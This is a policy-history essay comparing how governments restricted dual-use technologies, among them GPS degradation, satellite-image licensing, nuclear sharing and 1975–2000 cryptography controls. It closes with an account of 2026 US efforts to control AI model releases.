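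Pace and colleagues advised keeping the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal as an option until the military had demonstrated ways to block GPS locally. Their calculations suggested that the error achieved little. GPS could make Scud missiles and the North Korean No Dong 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, but the degraded signal provided most of that gain. The error mattered mainly if an enemy aimed a conventionally armed cruise missile at a small target without using corrections. One argument for leaving it on was that once civilians depended on an accurate signal, a president would find it politically hard to degrade it, even in a war. Pace and colleagues thought this argument was weakening as correction services spread.

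The National Research Council described in some detail how the error affected civilians. Car navigation needed accuracy of 5 to 20 metres, so it could not work without a correction service. The error made the aviation agency's planned system more expensive, and telephone companies hesitated to rely on GPS for timing. The council also cited Dyment's forecast that the market would reach $64 billion by 2004 without the error and $42 billion with it. Both figures seem to be totals for ten years of sales. Pace and his colleagues thought the commercial effect was unclear, because falling prices drove sales much more than accuracy did.

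President Clinton's policy took something from both studies. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), dated 28 March 1996, announced that the United States intended to end the error within a decade, which gave the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide every year whether to continue it, on the advice of the Secretary of Defense, who had to work with the transport and intelligence chiefs and other agency heads. Congress had also applied pressure. UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, an extract reprinted by a group of oceanographic laboratories, shows that the Pentagon could not use the error after 1 May 1996 unless it gave Congress a plan that included other ways of denying GPS to enemies. After these two measures, the error could not continue without review.

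The first yearly review ended the deliberate degradation of GPS signals, known as Selective Availability. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the change in coordination with other departments. Threat assessments had concluded that it would have "minimal impact on national security", and the military had shown that it could block GPS in a single region. Most observers had expected the degradation to last longer. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) listed theories about the timing, including that it would undercut Europe's planned rival system or help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. It then gave a more mundane explanation, that the military's own study had found the degradation unnecessary.

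The GPS error disappeared within a minute or two, shortly after midnight in Washington on 2 May 2000. At a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95 per cent of positions fell within 45.0 metres of the true one on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. That station used better equipment than most people had. Aviation Today put the new accuracy for ordinary users at 10 to 20 metres.

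The 2000 briefing lists dozens of benefits, including sending ambulances to the right side of a motorway, helping lobster fishermen find their traps, and tracking taxis, lorries and parcels more closely. In both the briefing and the 1996 policy, officials compared the security risk with the benefits but left out harm to society, including what cheap and precise tracking might do to the people who are tracked.

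Reducing quality works only while outsiders cannot restore it. It can also give other countries a reason to build a rival, so that they do not depend on a service somebody else can degrade. In 2007 an advisory board warned that keeping this feature on the next generation of GPS satellites would create mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. That September the government decided to buy the satellites without it, as the official page *Selective Availability* records. Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. American officials also tried reduced quality with encryption, by letting companies export only weakened ciphers.

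### Limits tied to foreign availability: satellite images

The first American limits on civilian satellite images were secret. In the 1960s the government did not admit that it had spy satellites, and it kept civilian instruments far less sharp than its own. The first Landsat, a civilian satellite for mapping land and crops, was launched in 1972 and could distinguish features about 80 metres across. These limits became much less useful in 1986, when France launched SPOT and began selling images with 10-metre detail.

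A 1992 law made it easier for American companies to get licences for imaging satellites, and a presidential policy of March 1994 let them sell much sharper images. In return, the government kept the power to order a company to stop taking or selling images during a crisis, known as shutter control. Ikonos, launched in 1999, was the first commercial satellite to provide images with one-metre detail. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country instead of using shutter control. Officials long barred companies from selling ordinary photographs with detail finer than 50 centimetres, and in 2014 agreed to relax the limit to 25.

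In 2020 the Commerce Department replaced most such limits with a comparison. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership in Commercial Satellite*, the government now has to look at what the market already offers before it restricts an American company. The rule itself, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts satellite systems into three tiers:

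- **Tier 1:** Somebody outside the American licensing system, such as a foreign company, already offers substantially the same data. The licence carries only basic conditions.
- **Tier 2:** Only other American licensees offer such data. The company must also obey temporary orders to limit what it collects or sells, and needs the owner's consent to take detailed pictures of another spacecraft.
- **Tier 3:** Nobody offers such data. The company has the Tier 2 duties, and the Defense and State Departments can ask for further temporary conditions.

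Two data products are "substantially the same" if a buyer could use one in place of the other. Data count as available only if people outside governments can obtain them readily and consistently, so data from a foreign spy satellite do not count.

The radar satellites of Umbra, a Californian company, show how the tiers work. Radar can make images at night and through cloud, and the Pentagon worried that it could track targets on the ground. An early draft of the rule would have limited radar images to a resolution of 25 centimetres and banned companies from sending radar data abroad, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020). The final rule has neither provision, but Umbra's licence temporarily imposed the 25-centimetre limit.

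Temporary conditions exist only in Tier 3, so officials must have found nobody else selling what Umbra's satellites could produce. For a new system in that tier, Defense and State have 21 days to propose conditions. Commerce then considers six questions, including whether the risk is "specific and compelling" and whether a less restrictive measure would deal with it, but it must accept the other departments' findings on them as final. The department that wants a restriction therefore largely decides whether it is necessary, unless Commerce takes the dispute to a higher committee.

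A temporary condition lasts up to a year from the time the government first sees suitable data from the satellite. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time. After that it lapses unless the Secretary of Defense or State personally asks for more time.

The first conditions expired on 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. NOAA, the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, removed 39 conditions, including all those on X-band radar, the type Umbra uses (Office of Space Commerce, *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*). On 7 August Umbra (2023) published a radar image with 16-centimetre resolution, which it called the sharpest commercial satellite image ever released.

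Expiry did not by itself move Umbra out of Tier 3, so that tier's standing duties still applied. The system belongs in Tier 2 if another American licensee offers equivalent images, and in Tier 1 if a foreign company does. In Tier 1, its operator no longer has to obey temporary orders.

Umbra's cap expired while the company was still ahead of its competitors. A time limit stops a restriction from outliving its purpose, but it can give away a lead that is still worth having. The personal request protects against that, and evidently neither Secretary thought 25-centimetre radar images justified one. Comparing products has a different weakness, because officials stop restricting American companies once a foreign one catches up, even if hostile buyers then have two suppliers instead of one.

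### Chosen recipients: access permits

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and run reactors, but much of what they needed to know was still Restricted Data. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began to issue access permits, which let companies read secret reports on the civilian uses of atomic energy but not on weapon design. A company had to show that it could use the information in its business, obtain security clearances for its staff and keep the papers under guard. Hundreds of companies obtained permits.

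The Commission had already tried something similar inside the government. Quist records that in 1948 it agreed to let members of the armed forces with only military clearances see certain data on the use of atomic weapons, but not on their design or production.

When a government chooses the recipients, the technology goes to those most able to use it, and the government knows who has it. This also favours established companies. A small firm or university department that cannot afford guards and clearances has to wait, and a company that builds on secret data cannot freely publish, hire foreigners or sell abroad. AI developers face the same objections when they give a powerful model to trusted partners first.

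A government can stop a company's work by cancelling its permit, but the engineers keep what they have already learned. This happened when the Commission ended private work on centrifuges in 1967.

Technology released only to selected recipients can also leak through their employees and subcontractors. The Dutch had kept centrifuge work secret since 1960, but in the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor to a European company that was developing uranium centrifuges. He translated secret design documents for the project, returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what he had taken to build the country's enrichment programme.

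### Release on promises: Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and American secrecy could not stop other countries from building reactors. On 8 December that year, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international agency for peaceful use. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The 1954 Act let the United States share civilian nuclear technology with any country that signed an agreement and guaranteed not to use it for weapons.

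The largest release came in August 1955, when the United Nations held a scientific conference in Geneva. Delegates from more than 70 countries exchanged over a thousand papers, and the Americans flew in a small working reactor. The papers included methods of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Engineers wanted to use plutonium to fuel power stations, but the first Soviet bomb had also used it.

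Supporters of releasing reactors in exchange for promises argued that a country refused by one supplier would get a reactor from another, while a supplier that agreed could at least set terms. Most countries that received research reactors never built a bomb.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement defined "peaceful purposes" or gave the supplier a right to inspect the reactor. The reactor started up in 1960, and in 1964 India opened a plant nearby that extracted plutonium from its fuel.

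In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material in any nuclear explosion. Gandhi did not accept his reading of the agreement. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the Canadian-supplied reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The term had some credibility at the time because the United States had tested nuclear explosives for excavation. But a device that can move earth can also destroy a city, so India now knew how to make a bomb, whatever it intended.

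Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended cooperation in 1976. India kept the reactor Canada had supplied and ran it until 2010. In response, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export terms. They began to require inspections and a promise not to use the exports to make any nuclear explosive.

It is hard to say how much Canada's reactor contributed to India's nuclear test. India had capable physicists and would probably have built a plutonium-producing reactor without help. But its own large reactor did not start up until 1985, which suggests that the test would have come years later without the Canadian one.

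A promise works best when the supplier can check it and still has something to withhold. In 1974 Canada could not effectively check India's promise, because it had no inspectors at Trombay, or enforce it by withholding fuel, because India could make its own for the reactor.

### Refusal

Refusal makes most sense where few people have the knowledge and others would need scarce materials or skills to reproduce it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied refusal much more widely. As Quist records, it forbade any exchange with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. Congress never made that declaration.

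The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, more than three years after the first Soviet test. The ban had forced Britain to spend time and money repeating American work, while the Soviet Union used what its spies had taken. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon information with Britain again.

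Refusals tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Under the 1946 Act the Commission could declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Its second director of classification found that hard to conclude about any piece of information, since nearly everything might help an adversary somewhat. In March 1947 the Commission told its staff that, on certain topics, they could not release information just because it had been published abroad after March 1946. The satellite rule of 2020, by contrast, treats foreign availability as a reason to lift restrictions.

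The best argument for refusal is that an official who refuses this year can still choose full or partial release next year, whereas nobody can take back a paper read at Geneva. Waiting has the value Arrow and Fisher described only if somebody reviews the decision later. The GPS policy required a new decision every year, but the 1946 Act never required one.

The table compares the choices. Its last column gives a sign that officials could watch for without waiting for a disaster.

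| Choice | How a government reverses it | Who can evade it | Sign that it has stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced quality (GPS) | Restores full quality, or degrades it again at a cost to users who have come to depend on it | Anyone who can correct the fault or use a rival service | Ordinary users routinely buy corrections |
| Limits tied to foreign availability (satellite images) | Relaxes them as rivals improve, or orders a temporary halt in a crisis | Buyers who go to foreign suppliers | Foreign companies sell an equivalent product |
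| Chosen recipients (access permits) | Cancels the permit, but recipients keep what they have learned | Employees and subcontractors who pass it on | People without permits turn out to know the same things |
| Release on promises (the reactor at Trombay) | Withholds fuel, parts and help, but the recipient keeps the equipment | The recipient, by interpreting the promise in its own way | The recipient disputes the wording or refuses inspection |
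| Refusal (the 1946 Act) | Releases the technology at any time | Spies, independent discoverers and other suppliers | Outsiders publish the same results or build the same thing |

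## Cryptography from 1975 to 2000: control attempted and abandoned

Between 1975 and 2000 American officials tried most of these choices on one technology, cryptography. Until the 1970s governments did almost all the work in the field, and the NSA dominated it in the United States. Then banks began to move money by computer, and university mathematicians began to study ciphers. The NSA tried to influence what companies built, what scholars published and what exporters shipped. It gained some years of delay, but by 2000 the government had given up most of these controls.

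### An invention made twice

Older ciphers use one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the sender and recipient have to share that key safely beforehand. In public-key cryptography, each person has two linked keys and publishes one. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. The system is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the published one. In RSA, the best-known method, doing so would mean finding two huge prime numbers from their product.

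James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ in Britain, proposed the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. His colleague Cocks found a version of what was later called RSA in 1973, and Williamson soon found another method. GCHQ kept all of this secret. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University independently published the idea. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which is named after their initials.

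Secrecy had therefore kept the idea out of the open literature for six years and the RSA method for about four. GCHQ concealed its own part for another 20 years, until December 1997, the month after Ellis died. It then began to publish six papers that its staff had written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Diffie accepted that the staff had made the same discovery.

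Britain gained little from its long silence. GCHQ did not use the method in the 1970s, when computers were slow, and it took out no patent, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held an American patent on RSA until 2000. The British discovery also shows how hard it is for officials to recognise when an outsider is approaching a secret. According to an internal NSA history, later released in part, the agency still regarded the RSA technique as secret in 1977. It had reviewed Rivest's application for a government research grant, but the wording was so general that nobody noticed the threat.

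NSA staff also underestimated the technique. In internal essays from 1981, an NSA writer objected that public-key messages would need keys of about 1,000 bits, that a single transmission error would ruin a message, and that an impostor could hand out a key under somebody else's name. The agency was not ready to accept public-key cryptography as "a wave of the future". Impostors were a real problem, and engineers later dealt with it by having trusted organizations vouch for keys. But the NSA went on to use public-key methods in its secure telephones, and nearly every website now relies on them.

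### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that sets technical standards, asked companies for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM had one called Lucifer. Horst Feistel, a researcher there, had developed it before there was any market for it, and the company had then offered it to Lloyds Bank in London to secure cash machines. The bureau had little expertise in ciphers and asked the NSA to judge the entries.

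The NSA disagreed internally about whether to help. Its codebreakers feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was listening to the telephone calls of American government offices and defence companies on a large scale. The side that wanted to protect American communications won. According to the NSA's history, the agency then hoped for a cipher that would resist everything except a massive search through all possible keys and be popular enough to drive out competitors.

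Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of that search, because a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. IBM was working with 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, which would have made the search 65,536 times shorter. They settled on 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The bureau adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Hellman and other critics immediately said that a 56-bit key was too short, and they suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the design. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), cleared the agency of tampering. It said that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but did not mention that the agency had asked for 48 bits. The NSA's own history reveals that request, but the agency blacked out the passage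 when it first released the history.

Public estimates of how long it would take to try every key varied enormously. The last two rows of the table show what happened, according to *Data Encryption Standard* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the later name of the standards bureau.

| Year | Source of the figure | Estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The standards bureau | 17,000 years on its existing machines |
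| 1976 | Most experts at the bureau's workshop | 6 months to 10 years, on a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million |
| 1976 | One dissenting scientist | One day, on a $72 million machine that somebody could build by 1990 |
| 1978 | Most scientists whom the Senate staff consulted | DES more than adequate for at least 5 to 10 years |
| 1997 | Volunteers who pooled their computers | Key found in about 5 months |
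| 1998 | A purpose-built machine costing $130,000 | Key found in about 4.5 days on average |

The bureau's estimate that breaking DES would take 17,000 years was a poor guide, because it was based on the bureau's own machines, which no serious attacker would have used. The scientists who said DES would be safe for 5 to 10 years were probably right about ordinary criminals, though the public cannot know what foreign intelligence services could do. The mistake was to keep the standard for so long. People could see in 1976 that faster computers would make a fixed-length key easier to break. The bureau promised to review DES every five years, but it renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993.

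Critics who suspected the NSA of putting a trapdoor in DES were wrong. The changes the agency suggested to the tables that scramble the data appear to have strengthened DES against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains. But IBM kept some of its design criteria secret at the NSA's request, according to *The Data Encryption Standard*, part of a 1987 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, so outsiders could not tell whether the changes had improved DES or sabotaged it. The resulting suspicion damaged the agency's later proposals.

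DES crowded out competitors, as the NSA had hoped. By 1986 the agency had certified more than 400 products that used it. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and offered secret designs instead, which alarmed banks that had built their systems on the standard. In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for civilian standards to the Commerce Department's standards bureau. The bureau has a duty to support American business, so the government now had an agency to argue for the commercial benefits of encryption.

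### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 the IEEE, an engineers' association, was preparing a conference on cryptography in Ithaca, New York. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn the association that cryptographic systems were on the government's list of munitions and that publishing some of the papers without approval might break the export rules. The letter was on plain paper, but a reporter for *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

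Researchers asked lawyers whether they could go to prison. At Stanford, Hellman consulted the university's lawyers, and the presentations went ahead. The Senate staff concluded that Meyer had acted alone, but according to the NSA's history, he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where officials were considering several ways to stop publication. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying such export rules to publications was unconstitutional (Foley, *Regulating Contested Reality*, 2019).

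The agency had more legal power over patents. In 1978 it had secrecy orders placed on two civilian inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act. One was a cipher device by University of Wisconsin professor George Davida. The other was a voice scrambler that four men in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, had developed after hours in a garage with their own money, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government withdrew both orders before the end of the year. It had never shown the inventors what harm their devices would do. Officials made a foreseeable error in treating a university professor and a garage workshop like defence contractors, who expect secrecy and are paid for it. Civilians could complain publicly about an order without revealing the invention, and the complaints drew far more attention to cryptography than the patents would have.

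### Inman's case for control

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter. Senior staff gave him the choice of doing nothing, asking Congress for new controls, or seeking voluntary cooperation from companies and universities. The codebreakers who favoured doing nothing argued that any public discussion would prompt foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, to buy better cipher machines.

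Inman had good reason for that fear but could not explain it in public. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 countries. In the 1980s about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read came from its machines. A customer who learned to test a cipher properly might have stopped buying the machines.

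Inman first tried legislation. Daniel Silver, the agency's chief lawyer, drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violations. Congress never seriously considered it. President Carter was moving away from such control, and in November 1977 he divided responsibility for protecting communications between the Defense Department, which kept national security matters, and the Commerce Department, which took the rest. The two departments then disputed the boundary, and the White House had not settled the matter when Carter lost the 1980 election.

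In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by a director of the NSA. He said that some people worried that the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little". He argued that uncontrolled publication put American codebreaking in serious danger. He conceded that the government might have to permit free exchange of most research and restrict only the hardest cases.

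The NSA's internal essays explain the reasoning behind the speech. If first-class American mathematicians probed deeply into codebreaking, they would probably educate the countries whose messages the agency read. They might also publish a method that endangered American systems, though this was less likely. The essayist thought the government had little leverage. Officials had made "half-hearted attempts" to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons, but the public saw no similar danger. The government paid for nearly all serious unclassified research on the subject, but the officials who awarded the grants mostly came from universities and believed in open publication.

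Inman's estimate of the danger was sound but incomplete. Ciphers did improve and spread, and the agency must have lost intelligence as a result. But Inman did not estimate how long a restriction would delay foreign mathematicians, who were reading the same journals, or what Americans would lose if their own ciphers stayed weak. Frank Rowlett, a senior American codebreaker, had argued since the Second World War that protecting one's own messages mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

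### Voluntary review of research papers

A visit to the University of California at Berkeley persuaded Inman that academics would negotiate. He and a group of hostile professors spent an hour failing to understand each other. The vice chancellor then asked the professors what they would do if Inman were telling the truth. They wanted a go-between whom both sides trusted. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, agreed to run a study group, and the National Science Foundation paid for it.

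In 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of review before publication. Its terms were mild:

- **Submission.** Authors could send papers on a narrow range of cryptographic subjects to the NSA before publishing them. Nobody had to.
- **Changes.** The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but could not order them.
- **Appeal.** An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA chose two members and the president's science adviser chose three, as Wallerstein explains.

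Hellman voted for the voluntary procedure after Inman privately persuaded him. Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, dissented because he opposed any controls on academic work. He objected partly to the precedent, since a voluntary procedure could become compulsory once people were used to it.

By 1982 authors had submitted 25 papers, and Foley found no serious dispute over any of them. The agency asked for few changes, and most were easy to make. In one case the agency helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's inventions, and Shamir thanked it. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council found no sign of long-term harm to research.

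This is good evidence that the review did not censor much, but weaker evidence that it protected anything. An author who expected trouble could choose not to submit, and foreign authors had no reason to take part. The main gain was probably trust, since each side learned what the other was worried about. The NSA also began to fund academic cryptography, and Hellman was one of the first to apply. In 1980 the agency had tried to take over all such funding from the National Science Foundation, but the White House decided that both should fund the field.

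In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, called for scientists in other fields to submit their work for review too. Later that year, the Corson panel proposed something similar for a small "gray area" of university research and recommended leaving the rest open.

### Weaker ciphers for foreigners

Officials now controlled little of what scholars wrote, but they still controlled products. Ciphers remained on the munitions list, and by the early 1990s a company could easily export encryption software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and trying them all takes 1/65,536 as much work as trying every DES key. Like the degraded GPS signal, this was in effect a partial release, with full-strength software available at home and weaker software abroad.

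The rule assumed that foreigners could not get better ciphers elsewhere. But the design of DES was public, and any competent programmer could write a version of it. A March 1994 study cited in the NSA's history counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries. Officials knew of such counts at the time, but answered that available products were not necessarily used, and that most buyers took whatever encryption came with their American software.

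That answer was reasonable, because few people go looking for a separate encryption program. But it meant the rule worked best against ordinary customers who had no reason to hide from American intelligence, and worst against governments and careful criminals. The rule also weakened protection inside the United States, because some companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product and shipped only the weak one. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days.

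### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a mass-market encrypted telephone that used DES. Until then only the codebreakers had worried much about private cryptography. Now the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared that criminals would use such telephones to defeat its wiretaps.

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting an encryption chip called Clipper in telephones. The chip used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The government would split a copy of each chip's key into two parts and give one to each of two agencies. Police with a warrant could obtain both parts and listen to calls. In exchange, users would get much stronger protection than DES offered against everyone except the government, and companies could export the telephones.

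Almost every written comment from the public opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council, but the administration adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. Critics objected that a store of everybody's keys would be an obvious target for thieves and spies, and that outsiders could not examine Skipjack because it was secret. They also argued that foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held, and that a criminal could choose another product.

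Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep Skipjack's full strength while preventing the police from listening. Each chip sent a block of data that let the police identify its key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks in place of the real one until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average, or less than an hour.

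AT&T had put Clipper in its telephone, but few people other than government buyers wanted the phone. Officials could have foreseen most of this, since public commenters had warned them before they adopted the standard. They could not easily have foreseen the flaw Blaze found, but open review of the design might have revealed it earlier.

### A program on the internet and a student's paper

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in June 1991. A Senate bill had urged companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before such a law could pass. Others posted PGP on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it.

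The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence. It dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges and never explained why. Prosecutors would have had to prove that posting a program within the United States amounted to exporting it. By then the program had spread widely, and the investigation had made it famous. Vermeer concludes from several technologies that governments find information much harder to control than physical equipment.

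The rules were also inconsistent between print and disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but that a disk with the same code was a munition. The following year MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could buy and scan.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether a short cipher program and a paper describing it needed an export licence, and officials told him that they did. He sued on constitutional grounds in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

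A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The rules let officials refuse a licence for almost any reason, set no firm deadline and gave applicants no proper way to challenge a decision in court. The dissenting judge thought that source code mainly makes a machine do something, so a licence requirement was not aimed at speech. In September the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules first. The government avoided a final judgment by giving up the restriction, as it had in the case of *The Progressive*.

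### The 1996 report and the end of most controls

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study cryptography policy as a whole. The committee had 16 members under Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, and included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen members accepted security clearances and heard the secret arguments for control.

In May 1996 the committee concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of cryptography. It wanted no law against making, selling or using any form of encryption inside the United States, and recommended that companies be able to export DES-strength products easily. It did not want to abolish export controls, which it thought still gained intelligence agencies some time, and it advised the government to help the police adapt. The members who had seen the secret evidence said that the public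 could debate the subject reasonably without it. This undercut the argument, which officials had used since 1977, that critics would agree with them if they knew what the government knew.

The controls then came apart in stages:

- **Late 1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys.
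- **1998:** The government dropped that promise as a condition for 56-bit exports, and let banks, insurers and some other industries abroad have stronger products.
- **January 2000:** Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could post source code on the internet if they notified the government.

Foreign competition and the court case both pushed officials towards these changes. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies that could not sell strong encryption were by then plainly losing sales, though the forecast of $60 billion in losses by 2000 came from the industry, which was arguing for looser controls.

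The standards bureau had also changed its methods. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to DES, and published the entries so that rivals could attack them. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgians that uses keys of 128 bits or more. The NSA reviewed the finalists but did not shorten the key.

### What control gained

The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption. Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography" in 1976, but most foreign buyers of American software could not get strong encryption with it until 2000. During those years the NSA probably read a great deal that it otherwise could not have. Its successes are still mostly secret, so any public account will understate them.

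The government caused only part of the delay. Computers were slow, the patent on RSA discouraged some companies, and customers had little interest. The NSA noted in 1981 that buyers were in no rush to acquire DES equipment, even though the government had approved it. Export rules mattered most in the 1990s, when the internet created a mass market and companies would otherwise have built strong encryption into ordinary software. This suggests that the rules delayed strong encryption for most users by perhaps five to ten years, though nobody has measured the effect.

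In December 2015 James Comey, the FBI's director, told senators that one of the gunmen who attacked an exhibition in Garland, Texas, had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas on the morning of the attack, and that the FBI still could not read them. Officials had predicted this kind of loss in 1993. A key-recovery rule might have prevented it if the gunman had used a product that obeyed the rule.

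Other evidence suggests the loss was smaller. In 2000, the first year American courts reported encryption in wiretaps, police encountered it 22 times, and it never stopped them from reading the messages. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had greatly overcounted the locked phones it could not open. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, said in 2015 that the agency had learned to cope without Clipper, largely by collecting data about who was communicating with whom. Intelligence agencies had the money and time to adapt this way, but a local detective with one locked phone often could not.

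### Weak ciphers in 2015

The export rules caused harm well after the government relaxed them. To serve foreign customers, engineers in the 1990s built weak encryption options into the software that secures websites. Few people removed these options after 2000, because old browsers might still need them and they seemed harmless as long as nobody chose them.

In March 2015 researchers described an attack they called FREAK. When a browser asks a website for a secure connection, the two agree on a cipher. An attacker on the network could alter the browser's request to ask for a 512-bit export-grade RSA key, which many websites still supplied. Flaws in several popular browsers made them accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key in a few hours, for about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic.

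More than a third of websites with valid certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site. Two months later, another team showed that a similar attack, Logjam, worked on the export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method. The team found that about 8 per cent of the million most popular domains were vulnerable to it. Companies fixed the browsers quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack widely.

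Critics in the 1990s had warned that weak export ciphers would hurt Americans too, and Doligez had shown how weak they were. Few foresaw that the danger would outlast the export rule by 15 years and reach people who had never used the weak version. It lasted because old software is replaced slowly, which also makes the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 hard to deal with.

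## How AI model releases were decided in 2026

Between April and December 2026, American officials tried several kinds of control on AI models, as they once had on ciphers: examination before release, an export ban, approved lists of customers and voluntary promises. The government published few of the documents, so much of what the public knows comes from the companies, letters quoted in the press and unnamed officials.

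### From a limited release to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a small group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model's ability to find software flaws made wider distribution too risky, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic chose the recipients as members of Project Glasswing, a programme for closing security holes before attackers could use them.

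The warning alarmed officials. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser and now co-led his council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was some truth in this, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story on AsiaOne.

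Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two documents were otherwise practically the same.

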